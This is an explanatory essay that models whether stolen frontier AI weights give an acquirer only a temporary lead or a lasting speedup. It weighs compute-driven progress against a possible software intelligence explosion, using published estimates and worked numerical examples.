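# Does compute growth limit stolen AI weights to a one-time gain?

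## What a thief of AI weights gets, and why compute is counted separately

The weights of an AI model are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and modify it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access over the internet. Developing such a closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks. The report found no publicly confirmed case of weight theft up to December 2025, but weights have leaked. The American research organisation RAND (2024) knew of one leak, or two on a looser count, that permanently put a leading model of the time beyond its developer's control. The press reports behind that count concern a language model from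 Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

The value of a stolen copy over several years is harder to estimate than the cost of making the model. Suppose a laboratory (the acquirer) trails the leading company (the developer) by two years and then obtains the weights of the developer's newest model. Suppose the model is good enough to do AI research, including writing training code, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The acquirer closes most of the gap on the day it starts running the model. The dispute is over whether it then improves at its old pace, only two years further along than it would have been, or improves faster from then on because the model helps build its own successor. A government choosing whether to spend on protecting weights or on controlling chip exports needs to know which.

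### What the weights contain and what they leave out

Training a frontier model takes processing power, data and a large stock of engineering knowledge, and the weights are the product of all three. For the 2023 generation, RAND cites thousands of years of work by a single chip for OpenAI's GPT-4, and reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing those weights would take the same inputs, but someone who already has them needs only the model's architecture (the plan of its layers and connections) and enough computing power to run it. An outsider may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

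The thief gets a working model and, very probably, its architecture, but not the training code, the training data, the records of failed experiments, or the developer's unpublished methods. RAND treats training data and source code as assets that a developer has to protect separately. Banerjee similarly writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post listing a thief's possible motives, that stealing weights "reveals the model architecture but not much else". The weights also don't come with chips, buildings or electricity.

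Banerjee allows one exception. If the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, or let it keep learning while staff used it, the weights may contain some trade secrets that the acquirer could extract by asking the model. A commenter on the post doubted that current models hold such secrets. Outsiders can't check, because developers don't publish which internal documents they train on. Weights do seem more likely to contain secrets the more closely a developer fits its models to its own codebase. Banerjee also cautions that a thief able to take the weights has probably taken many of the methods as well. Stealing methods is worth distinguishing from stealing weights alone, because stolen methods would also improve the models that the acquirer trains for itself.

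The closest familiar comparison to a stolen model is one with openly published weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, likens such a model to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Some developers publish the source code as well as the weights, but others don't. Anyone can download the best open model for free, so a thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over it. Banerjee thinks that if open models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, the weights of a model already on sale are not worth much more. He sees more value in a model that the developer uses internally and has not yet released.

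### Usable compute and its three uses

Compute is processing power. Here it means the AI chips that one actor has installed, powered and networked, measured by how much work they can do. Many chips that have been sold are not yet running. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimated that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equal in power to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, a standard data-center chip, but only 12 to 16 million were running. The lower figure assumes that a chip takes two quarters to go from sale to operation, and the higher one assumes a single quarter. Counting only the chips a developer owns would also miss much of its compute, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore counts what each developer uses. It estimates that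 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, some 17 times as much as two years before.

Developers use this capacity in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a finished model. In 2024 OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on the final runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. Experimental compute goes into earlier trials, such as training two small models, one with a proposed change and one without, to see which does better. Inference compute runs finished models, for example to answer a customer's question or write code as an AI agent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, and by 2025 inference took about half of the company's compute.

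Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their accounts before listing on the stock exchange, they found shares of 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). The remainder includes synthetic data and unreleased models, so not all of it is experiments, and the shares measure spending, not calculations performed. Even so, most of a developer's R&D compute spending goes on finding out what works, and stolen weights contain the result of that research but not the record of it.

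A company behind the frontier might not need the notes. Denain and Wu point out that it can learn from publications, rumours and the behaviour of rival models, and should then be able to skip many experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share of compute in final runs fits that idea but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

The split between uses matters because a stolen AI researcher needs compute from the acquirer's own stock. Each copy uses inference compute, and each experiment it proposes uses experimental compute. RAND's half a cent per thousand tokens is a fair guide to what one person would pay to misuse a stolen model, but a poor guide to the cost of running thousands of copies around the clock. Developers already face this demand on their hardware. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute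 going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, presumably from a very low base.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Better methods get more out of the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, *A*, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. If a new method halves the compute needed, *A* doubles. In the paper's example, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. This measure is narrow because it leaves out the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

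Effective compute, *A* × *T*, is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, multiplied by physical training compute, *T*. A laboratory with 100 units of physical compute and methods twice as efficient as the old ones can train as capable a model as a laboratory with 200 units and the old methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats a model's capability as a function of effective compute alone. A known weakness of this simplification is that some methods help only at large scale and would be less useful to an actor with few chips.

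Suppose the developer has *A* = 10 and *T* = 100, so its newest model embodies 1,000 units of effective compute. The acquirer has *A* = 5 and *T* = 20, so the best model it can train from scratch embodies 100. The theft gives the acquirer a model with ten times the effective compute of any it could train itself. But its own *A* and *T* don't change, so a new run from scratch would still produce a 100-unit model.

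The example is slightly unrealistic, because nobody would start again from scratch. The acquirer can train the stolen model further, or use its output to train new models. Companies already train on the output of rivals' models. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. Such copying is an inexpensive way to get near the level of the original. To go well beyond it, the acquirer needs more chips or better methods, and the stolen model can help with the methods if it is a competent researcher. Most of the disagreement is about how much it would help.

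### Ahead once, or faster from then on

Progress in AI is usually plotted on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Something that grows fourfold every year makes a straight line whose slope is its growth rate.

If the acquirer's effective compute is drawn as a line of this kind, a theft can shift the line up or make it steeper. An upward shift is a level effect, which leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. A steeper line is a growth-rate effect, which makes progress permanently faster, so the gain keeps widening. In the invented numbers below, the acquirer starts at 1 and grows fourfold a year without a theft. In the level case, the theft immediately multiplies its effective compute by four. In the growth-rate case, the theft raises the yearly growth factor from four to five.

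| Years after the theft | No theft | Level effect | Growth-rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 25 |
| 4 | 256 | 1,024 | 625 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 65,536 | 78,125 |

With the level effect, the acquirer always has four times what it would otherwise have had, which puts it exactly one year ahead. The absolute difference grows from 3 units to about 49,000, but the lead in time stays at one year. With the growth-rate effect, the acquirer has only a quarter more than it otherwise would have had after one year, but that ratio compounds, and in the seventh year the steeper growth-rate line crosses above the shifted level-effect line.

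*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. It notes that long-range forecasts depend far more on how fast this length doubles than on any constant factor. Similarly, two of Whitfill and colleagues' projections of OpenAI's compute start from different levels, but they ignore the difference because their forecast depends only on the slope.

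A level effect can take time to arrive. Suppose the theft lets the acquirer grow sixteenfold in the first year, after which growth returns to fourfold a year. At the end of the first year the acquirer is at 16, the same as in the level column, and it stays on that path. Someone watching during that year would see much faster growth and might well conclude that it was permanent.

This is why Banerjee's most worrying case is hard to classify. He imagines a developer with an unreleased model that makes AI research go five times as fast. A lagging country steals the model and speeds up its own research by the same factor, which would make it far easier to overtake the leader. The country's progress would stay faster only if it could keep finding improvements at that pace, and the record of other industries is discouraging. Cunningham and colleagues note that fields from agriculture to semiconductors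 have needed ever more research effort just to keep their rate of improvement steady.

People disagree about how stolen weights would affect a thief's progress. One view is that compute growth sets the pace of AI progress, so a theft would move the thief ahead once without changing how fast it progresses afterward. Others hold that automated researchers could improve algorithms quickly enough to keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, though Cunningham and colleagues judge, from a rough calculation, that this point has not been reached so far. A third view accepts that compute sets the pace but expects a capable stolen model to speed up the supply of compute, by earning money for more chips or by helping to design and build them. Some people accept that the gain comes only once but think it could be enough, because a race that lasts two or three years may end before a difference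 in the rate of progress becomes noticeable.

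## The view that compute growth sets the pace of AI progress

AI research requires experiments. If the number of chips limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, its rate of progress depends on how fast its stock of chips grows. Whitfill and colleagues put this idea into equations to study what would happen to AI progress if companies could no longer afford to expand compute as fast as before. They don't discuss theft, but their equations can easily represent it.

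### From compute to capability

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability, *Y*, by METR's 50% time horizon. This is the length of the software task, in the time a human expert needs for it, that a model completes half the time. Their first equation is

Y = F(A × C)

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *C* is physical training compute (the *T* of the earlier example). *F* can be any smooth function. The equation requires only that a doubling of *A* and a doubling of *C* have the same effect on the time horizon.

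The second equation describes how methods improve. It comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to explain growth through research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, and *E* is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much more experimental compute speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only about 41%. The exponent β measures how much harder improvement becomes as methods get better. If β were zero, a fixed stock of chips would raise *A* by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, each further percent takes more compute than the last.

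The equation is easiest to follow when λ and β both equal 1, because *A* then cancels out of the right side and progress depends on *E* alone. Suppose a laboratory starts at *A* = 10 and has enough experimental compute to add 10 a year. Its efficiency doubles in the first year, then rises by 50% in the second year and 33% in the third. To keep doubling its efficiency every year, the laboratory would have to double its experimental compute every year.

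The same logic works for other values. Dividing the equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If the top of this fraction grows faster than the bottom, *A* speeds up, and the bottom then grows faster too. If the top grows more slowly, *A* slows down. Growth settles only when both grow at the same rate, which happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

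Growth rates here are slopes on the logarithmic chart, so a quantity that quadruples each year has twice the growth rate of one that doubles. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, at the rate compute has been growing, any distance from this settled path halves within months.

The last step combines the two equations. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at γ times the sum of the growth rates of *C* and *A*. If final training runs and experiments take constant shares of a company's R&D compute, both grow as fast as the total, and

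growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

This result is useful only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because time horizons grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at a roughly steady rate over the same period. If both rates are constant, γ must be constant too, which means that *F* is a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic). They estimate γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95. Doubling training compute alone then lengthens the horizon by 37%, while doubling all R&D compute lengthens it by about 85% once the methods catch up.

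The growth rate of compute therefore sets the long-run growth rate of the output. If a company's compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, the horizon takes fourteen months to double instead of seven.

The value of λ/β is much less certain than the algebra, because nobody has measured it well. Working backwards from the horizon trend, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about twofold to 37-fold. Cunningham and colleagues separately get a ratio of about 1 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, both threefold a year. They also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when the later stages of training are included, which would put the ratio near 2. A value of 1 is a reasonable round number for the calculations below.

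### The assumption about research labor

Experimental compute is the only research input in the second equation. Whitfill and colleagues assume that neither human nor AI labor holds back progress, both because they find this plausible and because it simplifies the mathematics. The assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates by itself while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. They acknowledge this and limit the model to the period before any such explosion begins. The conclusion that compute sets the pace therefore follows partly from the assumption about labor. Someone who thinks good researchers can get much more out of the same experiments has no reason to accept that conclusion based on the algebra alone.

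An appendix adds human researchers, *L*, to the model by replacing *E* with E^(1−α) × L^α, where α is labor's share. For OpenAI, it assumes an α of 0.67 and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simple model. The difference is small, even though labor has two-thirds of the weight in research, because staff grow much more slowly than chips and because compute also contributes directly through bigger training runs.

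That reassurance holds for labor that a company has to hire, but if copies of an AI model count as researchers, *L* can grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year and the labor term is no longer minor. The formula E^(1−α) × L^α also allows extra labor to make up for missing experiments to a fair degree, which economists have not established for AI research.

### A test on two families of models

Researchers can check whether γ is constant without relying on the historical trends. If it is, the time horizons of models built with the same methods but different amounts of training compute should follow a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for every set of methods. Whitfill and colleagues chose two families whose models came close to differing only in compute, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less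 carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the horizons of the Qwen models from their scores on other benchmarks.

The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same body of text, which left the largest one with too little data for its size. Correcting for this with a standard formula for the best balance of model size and data raised the figure to 94.9%. A slightly bending curve explained 97.2%.

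This is decent evidence for the first equation over the range tested, though Whitfill and colleagues call it limited because it comes from two families and shows some bending. It isn't evidence for or against the second equation, which describes how methods improve, because the test holds methods fixed. Capability could follow effective compute closely even if clever researchers can raise *A* quickly on a constant stock of chips.

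Another doubt concerns time horizons as a measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. In the refit, difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Ability may therefore improve unsteadily even when time horizons grow steadily, and a γ estimated partly on tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range could be too high for tasks that take days.

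### The forecast, and what happened in 2026

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress. They took OpenAI's forecast of its spending to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumed that chip performance per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

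Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. The bending curve lengthens the delays further, so a 50% horizon of one week arrives seven years late instead of two.

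OpenAI's spending plans have grown since then. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend about $600 billion by 2030, and Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a higher projection in July. A presentation from the same month listed $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan warns that this figure includes infrastructure and may not be comparable with the February one. The broker Bernstein, counting only the contracts OpenAI has disclosed, estimated $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking in 2031, according to IT之家, in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

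A rough calculation shows that even the largest plan implies a slowdown. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If it spent $50 billion on compute in 2026, and a dollar bought 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, keeping up fourfold growth would take about $4 trillion from 2026 to 2030, or $2 trillion if it started from $25 billion. The $50 billion is a guess, but it fits the roughly $36 billion in revenue that Stan gives for 2026 and the $45 billion cash burn in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). A five-year total of $856 billion fits compute growth of about 2.5-fold a year. In the model, time horizons would then grow about a third more slowly than under fourfold growth. The higher plans therefore shorten the delays but don't eliminate them.

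Time horizons have grown faster than the model's starting trend. A chart by Poleg, based on METR's results, shows a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model at 16 hours needs about three and a half more doublings to reach a working month of about 170 hours. Starting from May 2026, that would take until mid-2027 at the faster pace and early 2028 at the slower one, compared with 2029 in the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended.

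This doesn't test the predicted delays, since compute growth wasn't expected to slow until about 2028. It does cast some doubt on the claim that horizons and compute grow in proportion. If horizon growth sped up, compute growth should have too, but Cunningham and colleagues note that data on the training compute of models since 2024 are scarce, so it is hard to tell whether it did. Part of the faster horizon growth may also come from the uneven scale that Fithian describes, since leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range during these years.

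There is disagreement even about the direction of the error. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks overstate real progress. He points to OpenAI's internal research tasks, where the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR's own staff accept that measurement has become a problem, and the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

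The most direct challenge to the model comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying internal data on performance, training compute and staffing. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports the main results. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

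If this is right, capability growth nearly doubled without a matching change in the input that is supposed to set its pace. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also cautions that the earlier period, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

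The finding is also weaker evidence against the model than it appears, for two reasons. First, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the second equation uses experimental compute, which could have grown faster. Second, a one-time rise in research productivity also speeds up progress temporarily, even when compute sets the long-run pace. Applying the equations to a theft shows how long the speedup lasts.

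### Stealing the weights alone

Neither Whitfill and colleagues nor the other works cited here apply these equations to a theft. The calculations below extend the model to that case, using round numbers and setting λ and β to 1. Suppose the acquirer from the earlier example, whose best model trained from scratch embodies 100 units of effective compute, steals a model that embodies 1,000.

The acquirer's own models keep improving at their old pace. If its compute triples every year, *C* and *A* both triple, so the effective compute of its own models grows ninefold a year. They match the stolen model when 9^t = 10, after 1.05 years. If its compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold and catching up takes 2.8 years. From then on, the acquirer is where it would have been without the theft.

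With γ at 0.45, ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. At the old seven-month doubling time, that is a one-time gain of between ten and eleven months.

A crude way to account for further training of the stolen model is to add its effective compute to the acquirer's own. After one year at the faster growth rate, the acquirer has 900 units of its own plus the stolen 1,000, and is about four months ahead of where it would have been without the theft. After two years it has 8,100 plus 1,000 and is less than three weeks ahead. Further training prolongs the gain but doesn't make it permanent.

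On this view, stolen weights stay useful longest to an actor whose compute grows slowly. Export controls that hold an acquirer's compute growth to 1.5-fold a year nearly triple the time during which a stolen model beats anything the acquirer can make. The controls still leave the acquirer worse off overall, with fewer chips to run the model on and slower progress afterwards. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the stolen model's lead. If efficiency really improves tenfold a year while compute triples, the acquirer's own models catch up in about eight months.

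### Stealing the methods as well

If a thief also takes training code and research notes, the acquirer's *A* jumps. In the example, the developer's *A* is 10 and the acquirer's is 5, so stealing all of the developer's methods would immediately double the acquirer's efficiency and benefit every model it trained afterward.

In the model it doesn't. Multiplying both sides of the second equation by A^(β−1) gives

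d(A^β)/dt ∝ E^λ

The right side no longer contains *A*, so each year's experiments add an amount to A^β that depends only on that year's experimental compute. Stolen methods also add to A^β, but their contribution stays the same size while the rest grows.

With β = 1 and compute tripling every year, the acquirer's efficiency would go from 5 to 15, 45 and 135 over three years without the theft, and from 10 to 20, 50 and 140 with it. The difference is always 5, but it falls from 100% to 33%, 11% and 4% of the efficiency the acquirer would have had without the theft.

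In general, the excess in A^β, as a proportion of its normal value, shrinks at λ times the growth rate of experimental compute. With λ = 1, it halves every 7.6 months when compute triples yearly, and every 20 months when compute grows 1.5-fold. It shrinks because compute has grown so fast that old research counts for little. When experimental compute triples every year, an actor has used two-thirds of its all-time total in the last twelve months. Stolen methods are equivalent to the experiments that produced them, and a year later the acquirer is running far larger experiments of its own.

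The table gives both sets of times, again with λ and β equal to 1.

| Yearly growth of the acquirer's compute | Time to match stolen weights worth 10 times its own best model | Time to match weights worth 100 times | Half-life of a one-time jump in *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.8 years | 5.7 years | 20 months |
| 2-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 1.05 years | 2.1 years | 7.6 months |
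| 4-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 6 months |

The long-run growth rate depends only on the ratio λ/β, but the half-lives depend on λ itself. If both exponents were 0.5, methods would improve at the same long-run rate, but stolen methods would fade half as fast, with a half-life of 15 months instead of 7.6. The available estimates cover only the ratio, so nobody can say with much confidence how quickly stolen methods lose their value.

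The equation also fits a lagging laboratory poorly, because it attributes the laboratory's efficiency entirely to its own experiments, when a follower learns from its rivals too. This learning is another reason the advantage from stolen methods would fade, since the acquirer would have picked up many of them anyway. However, some secrets might never leak, and rediscovering them might take larger experiments than the acquirer could run. In that case the equation understates how long the theft matters.

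### A lasting boost to research labor

The simple model omits labor, so accounting for a stolen AI model that does research requires the version with labor. Suppose that labor and experimental compute have equal shares (α = 0.5), that research labor would otherwise have grown as fast as compute, and that the theft permanently multiplies it by ten. The acquirer's *A* then ends up higher by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2, and stays that much higher. With compute tripling yearly, this puts the acquirer about six months ahead.

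This is the only one of the three gains that is strictly a level effect, meaning it neither fades nor grows. The lead from stolen weights falls to zero, and the lead from stolen methods shrinks toward zero. "One-time gain" is fair shorthand for all three, but it makes the benefit of stealing only the weights sound longer-lasting than it is.

Even the lasting boost is an idealization, because it requires the labor to stay at ten times what the acquirer would otherwise have had. In the main example, the acquirer's own models match the stolen one after about a year, and from then on they would do research just as well. Once the boost ends, the extra *A* it produced fades in the same way as the gain from stolen methods. An acquirer could keep the boost going by repeating the theft with each new model the developer finished.

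The boost takes a few years to have its full effect. In the example, *A* rises 7.3-fold in the first year, 3.6-fold in the second and 3.2-fold in the third, approaching the usual threefold. During the first year, effective compute grows about 1.4 times as fast as usual on a logarithmic scale. That is within the range of METR's estimates for Anthropic, but those estimates cover only one year of faster progress, so the speedup could be temporary.

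### Changing the slope

Faster compute growth gives an acquirer a different kind of benefit, one that increases every year. If its compute starts to grow fourfold a year instead of threefold, its effective compute grows 16-fold a year instead of ninefold. After three years it has 5.6 times the effective compute it would otherwise have had, and after five years about 18 times. In the simple model, only faster compute growth can raise the growth rate of effective compute, because λ, β and γ are constants that a theft doesn't change.

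In the version with labor, the line can also steepen if research labor keeps growing faster, rather than rising once. Copies of an AI researcher run on inference compute, so their number can't outgrow the acquirer's chips for long unless each copy needs less compute. But if each generation of models is better at research than the last, and finds improvements that make the next generation better still, labor could keep growing faster without more chips. People who expect software progress to outrun compute rely on this possibility, which Whitfill and colleagues excluded by assumption.

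## The view that software progress can outrun compute

Suppose an improvement halves the compute each automated researcher uses. The same chips can then run twice as many researchers, and the larger group can look for the next improvement. If this feedback is strong enough, it produces a software intelligence explosion, and an acquirer that triggered one would gain more than a head start.

### More researchers on the same chips

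The most detailed case for this view is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote for the research organisation Forethought. They consider what happens once AI systems can do every task in AI research, if the stock of chips stays fixed.

The chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second, and Forethought expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to replace a human expert might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of the expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The computing needed would fall as the software improved. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025,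 and they guessed that full automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

Whether progress then speeds up further depends on how fast improvements get harder to find. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The table shows three doublings under two assumptions about how many more papers each doubling needs than the one before.

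| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, if tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, if rising by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers needed triples from one doubling to the next, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows. If it rises by only half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the doublings get closer together as they approach a point eight months after the start. The boundary between slowing and accelerating progress is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles.

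Eth and Davidson express this with a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one. If *r* is 3, each doubling of efficiency takes 63% as long as the last. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, but software that starts with a doubling time of one month would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

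The definition of *r* doesn't depend on who does the research, so *r* can be estimated from the record of human researchers. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought then raised the estimate to about 1 to 4 to account for gains made after the main training run and for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. Each adjustment was at most a factor of two.

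Those upward corrections are judgments, and without them the estimates cluster not far above one. There is also a downward correction, because some of the progress credited to past researchers may have come from their growing supply of computing power for experiments. Eth and Davidson allowed for this by cutting their range to about 0.5 to 2, which leaves the threshold in the middle.

### Efficiency and capability both have to improve

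If a single number measures research output, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, weighted by the hours the tasks take people. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

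The tasks are complements, so plenty of one kind of work makes up only partly for a shortage of another. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, at 0.61. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and humans do the rest, unlimited compute can multiply the output of the human researchers by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is about six times what the humans could do alone, and with 90% automated it is about 370 times. Greater capability raises the ceiling, but only greater efficiency supplies the automated researchers needed to get near it. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, while improving only capability spreads a fixed number of automated researchers over more tasks.

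Both therefore have to improve fast enough. The equation for progress is the one from Jones that Whitfill and colleagues use, with research output in place of experimental compute. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when the level of AI technology, *A*, rises by 1%, and let μ be the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. On fixed compute and a fixed human staff, progress accelerates for good only if both of these exceed one:

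efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency returns are Eth and Davidson's *r*, applied to the cost of running models. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for each doubling of research input.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, by dividing the growth of efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by the growth of research staff (about 2.4-fold a year). For the capability returns, he uses the growth of METR's time horizons since 2023 and attributes 46% of it to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. His estimate of the capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

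He then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Capability alone was sufficient in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from an earlier period of AI development.

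The efficiency estimate could easily fall on the other side of the threshold. It pools four published rates, three of which lie between 0.92 and 1.17 (in logarithmic units per year). The fourth, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is 0.09. Dropping it and splitting its weight between the two other rates measured on training would raise the returns to about 1.2. Counting experimental compute as a research input alongside staff would lower them to 0.8. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs combined.

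The capability estimate has a larger margin, but the evidence for it is weaker than its size suggests. It depends on the distribution of long tasks, and only 15 of the 96 METR tasks in his sample took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, whereas research projects take weeks or months. Fitting the distribution to tasks of at least one hour, instead of four, would cut the capability returns to about 1.4, with the other inputs unchanged.

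### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a slightly better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. A 15% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about one point to the index. They also assume that a sustained 15% increase in research effort yields about 15% more efficiency. Each round of improvement is therefore larger than the one before if one more index point raises research productivity by more than 15%, and smaller if it raises productivity by less.

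For a rough comparison, they take the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive by 2026, or roughly 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have taken about an elevenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. A gain on engineering tasks also overstates the gain in research as a whole, since labor is only one of research's inputs.

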